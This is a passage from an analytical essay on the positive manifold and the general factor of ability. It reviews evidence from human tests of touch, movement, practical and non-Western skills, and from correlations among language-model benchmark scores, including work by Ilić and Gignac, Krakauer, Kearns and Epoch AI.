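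To see why this matters, suppose we change Thomson's model so that a test uses each of 100 executive bonds with probability 0.8 and each of 900 specialised bonds with probability 0.1. On average, a test then uses 170 bonds and shares 73 of them with any other test, which gives a correlation of 0.43. If each test instead drew 170 bonds evenly from all 1,000, the correlation would be only 0.17. This is just an illustration, because Kovacs and Conway's own model estimates the chance of solving an item instead of adding up bonds.

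Kovacs and Conway also cite brain damage, but as evidence against a single ability. An injury can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, which would be odd if people used the same ability for both. They add that scores on Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores have risen by 2 or 3 points in half a century. They concede that a defender of *g* could attribute such differences to narrower abilities beneath it, though they think the brain-damage evidence is harder to explain away.

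Under the theory, the positive manifold should persist across a much wider choice of goals, provided the tasks still demand a lot of attention and working memory. It should weaken for tasks that people do almost automatically, such as recognising a friend's face.

In mutualism, the correlations come from how abilities develop, so two tests can correlate even if they have no process in common. Van der Maas and colleagues adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that affect each other's growth:

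dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

If two abilities help each other equally, with M = c in both directions, and their limits are independent and equally variable, their final levels are proportional to K₁ + cK₂ and K₂ + cK₁. These levels correlate at 2c/(1 + c²), which is 0.38 when c is 0.2. With more abilities, weaker links are enough to produce a noticeable correlation. For ten abilities with c = 0.05 between every pair, each pair correlates at 0.21. The case of weak links matters because, according to the 2017 paper, improvement in one ability often carries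 over only weakly to others, and mostly to related ones.

If the two abilities hinder each other, c is negative and so is the correlation. The 2006 paper gives the example of becoming a chess expert, which may leave no time to specialise in anything else. Van der Maas and colleagues found that the positive manifold can persist despite a fair amount of such competition, as long as most links are helpful. Mutualism therefore predicts positive correlations among skills that support each other as people grow up, and weaker or even negative correlations among specialised adult skills that compete for practice time.

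## Human skills that IQ tests leave out

Johnson and colleagues left out tests of drawing, aiming, hearing and social perception, so the agreement they found between batteries doesn't show whether such skills belong to the positive manifold. Psychologists have investigated this by adding tasks that rely less on words and schooling, and tasks that matter in cultures other than their own.

### Touch and smell

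In *Overemphasized "g"*, Stankov (2017) accepts that *g* exists but argues that it is much smaller than its defenders claim. In his view, researchers assumed that all mental tasks correlate positively, concentrated on "higher mental processes", and soon dropped tests of the senses. He notes that with an average correlation of 0.29, which Carroll reported for mental tests, the first factor explains about 35% of the variance. In five studies that included sensory tasks, it explained an average of 23.8%.

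These percentages are not quite comparable, because the first factor's share falls as a battery adds tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.29, the share is 35% for twelve tests but 32% for 25. So the number of tests could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Pallier, Roberts and Stankov (2000), in *Biological Versus Psychometric Intelligence*, gave 25 tests to 108 adults, most of them graduates. Twelve were conventional tests of reasoning, knowledge, memory and visualising, six measured speed, and seven used touch. For the touch tests, participants wore a blindfold or put their hands inside a box, and had to recognise, for example, letters traced on a fingertip or the shape of a cookie cutter pressed into the palm. The first factor accounted for 25.9% of the variance across the 25 tests. Pallier and colleagues concluded that their data did not strongly support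 a general ability.

They published all 300 correlations, so we can check whether the touch tests were responsible. For the averages below, we reversed the scoring of the one touch test in which a low score meant good performance.

| Set of tests | Average correlation within the set | Average correlation with the conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 conventional tests | 0.26 | – |
| 6 speed tests | 0.27 | 0.16 |
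| 7 touch tests | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The 18 tests that did not use touch had an average correlation of 0.21, and adding the touch tests lowered it only to 0.20, so most of the general factor's weakness was present without them. The sample may have contributed to this weakness, because tests correlate less strongly among more able people (Kovacs and Conway, 2019).

We can estimate how closely a total of many touch or speed tests would correlate with a total of many conventional tests. When two batteries had the same average correlation within them, the limit was b/w. Here the averages differ, so the limit is b/√(w₁w₂), which is about 0.7 for touch and 0.6 for speed. This corrects for noise in individual tests, because noise lowers the correlations within a set as well as those between sets. Both values are well below the 0.99 that Johnson and colleagues found between IQ batteries, but well above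 zero.

The touch tests overlapped mostly with reasoning. The average correlation between the seven tests and Raven's matrices was about 0.4, as were the individual correlations for fingertip letters and the cookie cutter. The touch tests correlated at only 0.03 with vocabulary and general knowledge, so schooling and command of language are unlikely to explain why people who were good at the matrices were also good at recognising shapes by touch.

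However, several of the touch tests were conventional puzzles in another form. One was a letter-counting test that used fingers instead of letters, and another was a bead-memory test without sight. The fingertip test originally used numbers, but undergraduates got nearly all of them right, so Pallier and colleagues switched to letters, which were harder, to spread out the scores. Touch tasks hard enough to separate undergraduates from one another may need more thought than most of what people do with their hands.

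There is less evidence on smell. *A cognitive nose?*, a review of working memory for smells, covers three studies that compared people's memory for odours with their memory in other senses. Each found positive correlations with visual or verbal tests, but only for some of the tests. *Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* cites more than a century of positive correlations between *g* and hearing, sight and touch. Stankov doesn't dispute that these correlations are positive. He says he wants wider batteries mainly to cover more of the mind, not because he suspects that some mental tasks correlate negatively.

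### Movement

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists widely believed there was no general ability for skilled movement. This view came mainly from Robert Seashore and Edwin Fleishman. Fleishman proposed about eleven separate abilities, including reaction time and coordination of several limbs. But he never tested the same people on all of them, and relied instead on a series of overlapping studies.

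Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, tested 161 young adults who matched applicants to the US Air Force in age and education. Participants took 18 movement tests on a computer with a joystick and pedals, along with tests of reasoning, memory, learning, timing and mental speed. The movement tests covered four of Fleishman's abilities. A model that let these four abilities correlate freely fitted no better than one in which they all correlated perfectly, so the researchers preferred a single movement factor. None of their models of the movement tests fitted especially well, however.

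This movement factor correlated at 0.67 with the general factor of the cognitive tests and at 0.32 with a separate ability to judge short periods of time. Together, the two abilities accounted for 55% of the differences in general movement skill (the sum of the squared correlations). Like the 0.99 correlation between IQ batteries, these correlations are between whole factors, so single tests would correlate less closely.

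A correlation of 0.67 is strong evidence that the positive manifold extends beyond paper puzzles. But all the movement tests were new to the participants and used the same equipment, which would have been easier to use for anyone who had played flight simulators. Chaiken and colleagues say that movement skill matters in surgery, carpentry and athletics, but they tested none of these. Earlier researchers used simpler tests, such as tapping a finger or reproducing a rhythm. People's scores on these tests were consistent from one occasion to the next but did not predict athletic performance or skill at managing yarn-winding machines in a cotton mill.

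Practice also added a factor to the movement scores. It appeared when participants repeated the tests two days later, and most of its variation was unrelated to the cognitive abilities in the study. The skills of an experienced surgeon or carpenter might depend even less on general ability, but two sessions are too few to show this.

### Tasks closer to everyday goals

Most of these tests consist of small problems that take a few minutes. Stankov also discusses tasks that are more like what adults try to achieve. In one type, a person manages a simulated furniture factory and has to use feedback to work out how to increase its output. A meta-analysis of 47 studies, with 13,740 participants, found that performance on such simulations correlated with intelligence at 0.43.

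In a study of 296 people by Ryan, three simulations of managing an organisation correlated with one another at only 0.22 on average. They correlated slightly more with reasoning (0.26) and with acquired knowledge (0.34). If managing simulated organisations were a separate ability, the simulations should have correlated more with one another than with the mental tests. These results support the general factor fairly well, since it is related to performance on a task with an open-ended goal and there is no obvious rival ability.

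Avoiding biases in judgement is less closely related to *g*. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov measured seven biases, including overconfidence and the sunk cost effect, which is persisting with a failing project because of what has already been spent. The measures correlated with one another at 0.06 on average, and the bias factors correlated with reasoning and knowledge at 0.17. The researchers considered the measures reliable enough, so measurement noise is not the main reason these correlations are low. Even if the reliabilities were only 0.7, the standard correction for noise would raise the correlations only to 0.09 and 0.24.

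Emotional intelligence is harder to judge because of how researchers score it. In one test, people rate how strongly a photographed face expresses each of five emotions, and their score depends on how closely they agree with everyone else's ratings. Some researchers propose adding emotional intelligence to the standard scheme of mental abilities, and Stankov expects this would leave the first-factor share about the same. But he notes that scores based on agreement with others correlate at 0.42 with agreeableness, a personality trait, whereas ability tests usually have almost no correlation with personality. So the test may partly measure a tendency to respond as others do.

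Scoring is a more basic problem in economic games. In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to someone else, who has no say. Yamagishi and colleagues found that 31 of 446 residents of a Tokyo suburb kept everything in this game and in a prisoner's dilemma, and that these 31 had high IQs. The task joins the positive manifold if the researcher scores money kept, but not if the researcher scores money given away. Neither score measures skill, because anyone can hand over any amount in the dictator game. The choice reflects what the player wants, so an observer who assumes a goal for the player can mistake a difference in values for a difference in ability.

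### Herbal medicine and horse racing

*The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a study of whether practical and academic intelligence are separate. Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya on their knowledge of herbal medicines. The villagers considered this knowledge important for living there.

The relation with school-type tests was negative. In another work from the same year, Sternberg (2001) writes that the Kenyan schoolchildren whose traditional skills are most valued by their community tend to do worst on school tests. He compares them with Brazilian street children who run successful businesses but typically fail mathematics at school.

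The Kenyan sample had only 85 children. At that size, a correlation of −0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.01, so the study can't distinguish a weak negative correlation from none. But even a correlation of zero would be unusual for two tests of what children know.

A simple model shows how this could happen without any shortage of general ability. Suppose children divide a fixed amount of time between school and learning from their elders:

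1. A child's ability, a, helps with both subjects, and s is the extra time that the child gives to school.
2. The school score is a + s and the herbal score is a − s, leaving out constants.
3. If a and s are independent, with variances A and S, the covariance of the scores is A − S and each score has a variance of A + S.
4. Their correlation is therefore (A − S)/(A + S).

When the two variances are equal, the correlation is zero even though ability accounts for half the variance in each score. If S is twice A, the correlation is −1/3. An obvious follow-up is to teach all the children about unfamiliar plants for the same number of hours. If one general ability helps with both subjects, the children who do well at school should learn the plants faster.

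Some children had more chance to acquire the knowledge that the herbal test measures, but the same is true of the vocabulary tests in IQ batteries, and the school-type tests in this village might favour children who spent more time in class. Dismissing the herbal test for that reason alone would be inconsistent.

Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of *g*, rejected the wider theory that practical intelligence is separate from academic intelligence and predicts success in life at least as well. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), she argued that the theory was plausible only if one ignored considerable evidence against it, and that its empirical claims rested mainly on an "illusion of evidence" enhanced by selective reporting. Riot IQ, which sells an IQ test, adds that an early study used elite students, whose similar abilities would have lowered any correlation with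 *g*.

She was criticizing a book about the theory as a whole, so her argument doesn't directly refute a negative correlation in one village. But it is a reminder that task selection can bias results in either direction. Test builders drop items that fail to correlate, while a researcher looking for separate intelligences has a reason to publish the tasks that fail to correlate and leave out the rest, so we can't judge from a few striking exceptions how common exceptions are.

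Racetrack betting is another well-known exception. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker reported that regular racegoers, including some with low IQ scores, combined many variables in very complex ways to pick winners, and concluded that such reasoning doesn't depend on IQ. Hunt (2011), in *What Use Is Intelligence?*, cites their work as an example of fairly small studies of unique situations, which can detect only large relationships. Ceci and Liker could easily have missed a modest positive correlation between IQ and betting skill.

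Regular racegoers are also an unusual group. People who keep losing may well give up, so those with low IQs who remain could be the ones with particular talent or experience. University of Eastern Finland's *Men from Finland with higher IQ more likely to bet* gives some evidence of selection by IQ, reporting that among more than 15,000 Finnish men, those with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses. However, the researchers didn't measure how good the men were at betting.

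In a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn found that such knowledge does not transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. The racegoers' skill therefore looks like expertise in one subject rather than a second general ability that IQ tests had missed. Their skill still bears on whether one ability serves every goal, because it suggests that a person can be very good at reaching a complicated goal without scoring highly on the general factor.

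### Non-Western samples

The broadest evidence on the other side comes from Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*. They searched for existing data on mental tests from non-Western, nonindustrialised countries and ran a factor analysis on each sample. According to Riot IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), 71 of the 97 samples produced a single factor. In 23 of the other 26, the separate factors correlated and yielded one general factor above them, so a general factor appeared in 94 of the 97 samples.

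This is good evidence that the general factor is not unique to Western people. Warne told UVU, his university, that he and his co-author looked for places where a culture-specific trait would be least likely to appear.

Warne and Burningham varied both the tasks and the people, but the people more. The samples had taken different batteries, including translated Western tests, adapted tests, school examinations, neurological assessments and tests by local researchers. But Riot IQ reports that psychologists outside the West widely use Western-style tests and rarely see a need to add content specific to their own culture. Warne and Burningham were also looking for cognitive data, so they depended on what earlier researchers had regarded as cognitive. A battery of herbal knowledge, bargaining, tracking animals and settling quarrels would have tested more directly whether the tasks matter.

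Their criterion is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. The first factor accounted for about 46% of the variance on average, but Shalizi got about the same share from random positive correlations. The average correlation in each sample and the number of negative correlations would be more informative.

Wilson (2023) reviewed 57 studies of whether the structure of mental tests holds across cultures and found strong evidence that it does. These studies give the same tests to different groups, which is the right way to find out whether scores mean the same thing in each group, but it can't show what would happen with different tasks.

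### Three explanations of a low correlation

When a task barely correlates with *g* and neither noise nor a narrow sample explains why, the task may need little thought. If so, its correlation with *g* should rise as the experimenter makes it more complicated. The contrast between finger tapping and the Air Force's joystick tests fits this, though different people took them decades apart. Low correlations of this kind would mean that the general factor still applies to difficult goals, but not to the many goals that people reach mainly through habit, strength or a steady hand.

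People may instead have divided their practice time between skills. In that case, the correlation should be higher among beginners than among specialists. Chess players show this pattern: skill and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones, though part of that drop could come from ranked players being more alike. Divided practice is compatible with a general ability to learn, but it means we can't infer what people can do now from what they could have learned.

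Of the possible explanations, the most damaging to the general factor is that it is narrower than its defenders claim. To show this, researchers would need a reliable task that takes real thought, that people have practised equally, and that still doesn't correlate with *g* in a varied population. Biases in judgement come closest among the examples here, because they involve reasoning and few people train to avoid them. But Stankov suggests that they may partly reflect personality. If people differ in how willing they are to think a problem through, a low correlation with *g* might reflect a fixed tendency to think too little rather than a lack of the skill to answer correctly.

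### When "not cognitive" makes the manifold true by definition

A defender of *g* can answer almost any of these exceptions by saying that the task is not cognitive. Whether that reply is fair depends on the reason for excluding the task.

Raymond Cattell once gave Stankov a rough definition of "cognitive" as a reaction to stimuli that vary in difficulty or complexity. If the stimuli vary in how rewarding they are, the reaction belongs to motivation. Neither this definition nor Guttman's definition of an intelligence item refers to correlations, so the claim that all cognitive tasks correlate positively could turn out to be false. Unlike Guttman's, Cattell's definition would clearly include tests of smell and touch.

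The claim becomes circular if tasks are excluded because of their low correlations. Anyone who reclassifies each such task as personality, perception or mere knowledge will never find a counterexample, whatever people's abilities are like. Stankov comes close to this, although he wants broader batteries. He says measures of bias should correlate moderately with intelligence tests, and he doubts that they properly measure cognitive functioning partly because their correlations are lower than that. This may be a sensible way to group related abilities, but the positive correlations within the group then can't count as a discovery about all thinking.

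Local opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied what the Luo people of rural Kenya mean by intelligence. Warne and Burningham reply to arguments based on such beliefs by saying that widespread belief in elves is no evidence that elves exist. The Riot IQ article repeats the comparison and applies it to Western beliefs too. So if a psychologist feels that matrices are cognitive and herbal medicine isn't, that feeling is no better evidence than a villager's opposite opinion.

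Guttman's definition avoids circularity but is too narrow. If all the tasks it includes correlate with each other, that is a real finding about problems of this kind, but it is not evidence about goals such as winning someone's trust or staying fit into old age, which people may care about more.

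## Benchmark scores of language models

Guttman's definition fits most tests that researchers give language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a program can usually mark the answers as right or wrong. Researchers have run the same benchmarks on hundreds or thousands of models, and the scores correlate even more strongly than human test scores do. The cause is harder to identify, because the models differ in age, size, training data and maker.

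### Twelve tests from a public leaderboard

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with the scores of 3,862 models on the website Hugging Face. Many of these models were slight variations on one another. They removed the most redundant ones with a clustering program, and some others had disappeared from the site. They then removed near-duplicates, which were models that had the same number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and names that differed by no more than 20 single-character edits. This left 591 models.

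All 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, using a method that doesn't count the variance specific to each test toward the factor. Our formula for the first factor's share therefore gives a higher figure, at least 75% for 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73.

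Noise explains some of the gap between the correlations for models and those for people. A model doesn't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, and the median reliability of these tests was 0.97, compared with the average of 0.88 that the Wechsler manual reports for its subtests. The standard correction for noise, dividing the human correlations by 0.88, raises them only to between 0.51 and 0.57.

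The similarity of the tests probably matters more. Ilić and Gignac warn that it may have inflated the general factor, since the battery had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Its two history tests correlated at 0.97, and its three tests of specialised knowledge at 0.98 or 0.99. Two other tests, both on completing short passages, correlated at 0.95. If we keep only one of the five history and knowledge tests and one of the two completion tests, the average correlation falls to between 0.62 and 0.66, depending on which we keep. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so a good part of the difference between models and people disappears.

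Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". Gignac had argued earlier that an intelligence test needs tasks that are new to whoever takes it. A language model may have trained on very similar questions, in which case its score is closer to an exam mark and "achievement" would be a better name for what it measures. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. The correlations can't be used to distinguish them, because a student who studies the whole syllabus also does well in every subject.

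### Later models are better at everything

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks. It compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlations, which depend on the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch's methods swaps these figures, but its newsletter confirms that the higher figure is for benchmarks in the same category.

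If we apply the b/w limit from the IQ batteries, totals over many benchmarks from different categories would correlate at roughly 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. That is higher than our estimate of 0.7 between touch tests and conventional tests, but lower than the 0.99 that Johnson and colleagues found between IQ batteries.

Release dates complicate the comparison. Epoch points out that models several years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so a wide range of dates produces high correlations. Suppose that release date accounts for a share T of the variance in every benchmark, and that the remaining differences between models correlate at r. Two benchmarks then correlate at:

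T + (1 − T)r

If T is 0.6 and the remaining differences are unrelated across benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks still correlates at 0.6. Ten such benchmarks would have a first-factor share of 64%, even though a model that did better than others of the same date on one benchmark would be no more likely to do better on the rest.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available, and only 19 models had a complete set on his five core benchmarks:

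- MMLU
- GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems in words
- MATH, which has competition mathematics
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions

The first factor accounted for 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The lines accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance. All ten correlations between the remaining differences were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first factor accounted for 77% of their variance. So a model that scored higher than expected for its date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

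Removing the trend would probably lower Epoch's correlation between categories more than its correlation within them. If release date accounted for half of the variance in each benchmark, the correlation within categories would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and the correlation between categories from 0.68 to 0.36. The ratio of the between-category correlation to the within-category correlation would drop from 0.86 to 0.62. We don't know the real trend in Epoch's data, but the example shows how a shared trend can make different kinds of task look more alike than they are.

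However, removing the trend could also remove some of what we want to measure. A new training method that improves performance on all tasks is a real common cause, and it would show up in the data as progress over time. The trend would look the same if laboratories had separately improved each skill every year.

### Model size

Companies release small and large models at the same time, so size can produce correlations between scores even among models of the same age. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of problem from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm, counting objects and following logical arguments. The average rank correlation between kinds of problem was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters,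 the average was 0.48 and a few correlations were slightly negative.

Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for model size, and that including size as a variable shows such a factor to be illusory. An average correlation of 0.48 is already hard to reconcile with this. Size also accounted for at most 52% of the variance in scores on any kind of problem, and only 12% on one of them.

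Kearns's main evidence is that a factor with 72% of the shared variance was replaced by two factors with 41% and 36%. But he had both added size to his model and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the maximum. With the transformation alone, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come from the transformation. His model also allowed the factors to correlate with one another, so a general factor could still exist above them.

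Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They used individual answers from six benchmarks to compare six possible factor structures, and preferred one with a general factor that affects every question and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. After accounting for it, most of the separate factors hardly changed with size, though the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did rise.

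We don't think a link with size makes the general factor an illusion. In Thomson's terms, a larger model may have more bonds that help with many tasks. Size would then partly explain the factor, as a biological cause would in people. We still wouldn't know whether more parameters would help with goals unlike the benchmarks.

The thousands of models in these studies are also less independent than they appear. Hardy and colleagues note that many are versions of a few base models that someone has trained further, merged with another model or compressed. One base model's strengths and weaknesses can therefore appear in the data many times. Ilić and Gignac's filter catches related models with similar names, but probably misses many with different names.

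### Training data and training for the test

Krakauer suggests that language models' scores may correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The amount of this text each model learns from could matter, since something identical for all models can't explain differences between them. Internet text mixes law, medicine, history and computer code, so a model that trains on more of it will usually learn more about all of them. If the text includes benchmark questions and their answers, a model that trains on more of it will also have more chances to memorise them.

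Training for benchmarks could either raise or lower the correlations between scores. If one laboratory prepares its models for every well-known benchmark and another prepares for none, the first laboratory's models will score higher on all of them, and the correlations will rise. If each laboratory prepares for a different benchmark, the correlations will fall. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that those who publish their models' parameters do this more aggressively.

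Hardy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about which of these is more common. They divided up the variance in leaderboard scores and found that 8.6% was due to differences between contributors that applied to all benchmarks, and 3.7% was due to contributors doing better on some benchmarks than on others. The effect of what contributors did differently was therefore more general than specific. But contributors may differ in training data, computing power, tuning methods and even how well they documented the model, so we can't tell how much of the 8.6% is preparation for tests.

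Testing models on new questions similar to those in an existing benchmark would help to separate these explanations, because models that had memorised the old answers would lose their advantage. Models trained on that type of question would keep theirs, so the correlations could still reflect what laboratories choose to train for.

### How tasks become benchmarks

Epoch combines benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the index assumes that a model's expected score rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve:

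expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so models that were tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as there is enough overlap. A benchmark whose scores are only weakly related to those on the others gets a shallow slope and so has little influence on the index. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, which is high partly because the index is calculated from them.

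Epoch's stated aim is to collect benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". None of these criteria mentions correlations, so Epoch isn't selecting for a positive manifold in the way that test builders do when they drop items that correlate poorly. The criteria still exclude most of the tasks that someone could set:

- "Economically valuable" excludes goals that nobody would pay for, such as arranging the words of a novel by their third letter. Almost every possible ranking of outcomes is of this kind.
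- "Unsaturated" excludes tasks that the leading models already do almost perfectly. It resembles Jensen's requirement that scores must vary.
- "Widely used" excludes tasks that only a few people have thought of or care about.

Selecting for diversity has the opposite effect, but only among tasks that meet the other criteria. Epoch also requires scores to run from 0 to 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that rate models against one another, such as WebDev Arena.

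Excluding these tasks from an index of useful capability is reasonable, but whether it raises the correlations depends on why the scores correlate. If one ability helps with any task, scores on a benchmark of worthless tasks should correlate with the other scores. They may not if the correlations come from laboratories working on everything that customers want.

The correlations between tasks also depend on which systems are tested. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else. If we gave a set of games and exams to programs like this, each excellent at one task and useless at the rest, the correlations would be negative, because doing well on one task would mean failing the others. Studies of language models find a positive manifold among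 systems whose makers mostly wanted them to be good at many things.

### Trade-offs beneath the general factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. After he removed it from the scores on his five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24.

Most of that average correlation follows from how the general factor was removed. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. The remaining scores add up to about zero for every model, like the fixed total in the three-person example. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25. We should therefore expect that value even if models differ only in general ability and random noise, rather than the correlations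 near zero that Krakauer expected if a single factor explained everything.

The individual correlations are more informative, because some are far from −0.25. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 after he removed the general factor, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. These correlations suggest that some models are relatively better at difficult reasoning and others at more routine problems, although 19 models is a small sample.

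However, a relative strength does not imply a trade-off. Suppose a model scores 50% on both MATH and HumanEval, and its successor scores 80% and 60%. The successor is strong on MATH and weak on HumanEval compared with its own average, yet it is better than the older model at both. Krakauer's analysis of the time trend is also evidence against a trade-off. The lowest of its ten correlations was 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, so models that were unusually good at school arithmetic for their date also tended to be unusually good at graduate science.

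Krakauer also tested whether the trade-offs were stable. Using four benchmarks, he removed the general factor separately in two periods and found that four of the six correlations were negative in both. The other two were positive in one period and negative in the other. The four matches are weak evidence of stability, because four is the minimum possible with only two positive signs across both periods. Each positive sign can produce at most one mismatch.

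Trade-offs between skills may still exist but be hard to see. In the formula for the Kenyan children's scores, (A − S)/(A + S), let A now be the variance in how much laboratories spend on a model overall, and S the variance in how they divide it between two skills. If A is nine times S, the skills correlate at 0.8, even though every hour or dollar spent on one is unavailable for the other. Finding the trade-off would require comparing models with the same budget. Kearns's adjustment for size partly does this, and it lowered the correlations, but two models with the same number of parameters can have very different amounts of training.

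Hardy and colleagues found a more direct hint. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, but worse on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests what Hardy and colleagues call soft reasoning. The first effect was almost the same in repeated samples of questions, with a reliability of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the second was much less stable, at 0.47. Hardy and colleagues ask whether there is a "cognitive trade-off". Someone could test this by tuning copies of one base model to different degrees and comparing their raw scores on both benchmarks.

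### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's title refers to his claim that the general factor grew stronger and then declined. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using all the core benchmarks except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First-factor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
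| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The samples are too small to support this claim. With only three models, unrelated random scores on four benchmarks would give an average first-factor share of about 72%, so the 79% in the first row is very weak evidence. In the last row, a single correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are limited and treats the results for the last period as descriptive. His significance tests did not confirm a second factor in any sample large enough to test.

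His argument therefore depends mainly on the two middle periods. When he added GPQA Diamond, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. He attributes this to laboratories adopting different designs and specialising. He also argues that the time trend can't explain it, because each period is short.

This is possible, but a difference this large could also be chance. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has one from −0.05 to 0.96. The range of ability may also have narrowed. The earlier period included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. By the later period, the average score had risen from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ. A narrower range would by itself lower the correlations, as among Columbia's students.

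Krakauer also describes a "Great Rotation" in what the general factor measures, which happened when he added the model DeepSeek V3. The weights of the five benchmarks rotated by 6.4 degrees, more than in any earlier change. But weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.994 (1 would mean identical proportions), so they would rank the models almost identically.

### A second dimension named after Claude

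In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for structure beyond the general factor in a wider set of benchmarks. The benchmarks included tests of operating a computer, understanding videos and playing games, as well as mathematics and science questions. Epoch AI used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models.

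The first factor accounted for about half of the variance, and all the weights Epoch lists for it were positive. With dozens of benchmarks, that share of the variance implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 at most, well below the averages from Krakauer's five benchmarks and from Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests. The models and methods also differ, so the wider range of tasks may not be the only reason for the gap.

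The second factor was only borderline statistically significant. Its weights were positive for several agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, such as using a computer, and negative for two benchmarks that involve vision and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on this factor were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch therefore calls the factor "Claudiness".

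Some of the contrast again follows from how the factors are computed. The second factor must be at right angles to the first, so if all of the first factor's weights are positive, some of the second's must be negative. These results therefore don't show that Anthropic's work on agentic tasks made Claude worse at mathematics. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have strengthened the pattern, because the models most similar to a version of Claude are often other versions of Claude.

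Epoch uses the second factor, Claudiness, to distinguish two explanations for the first. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though this spending might also improve performance on other tasks.

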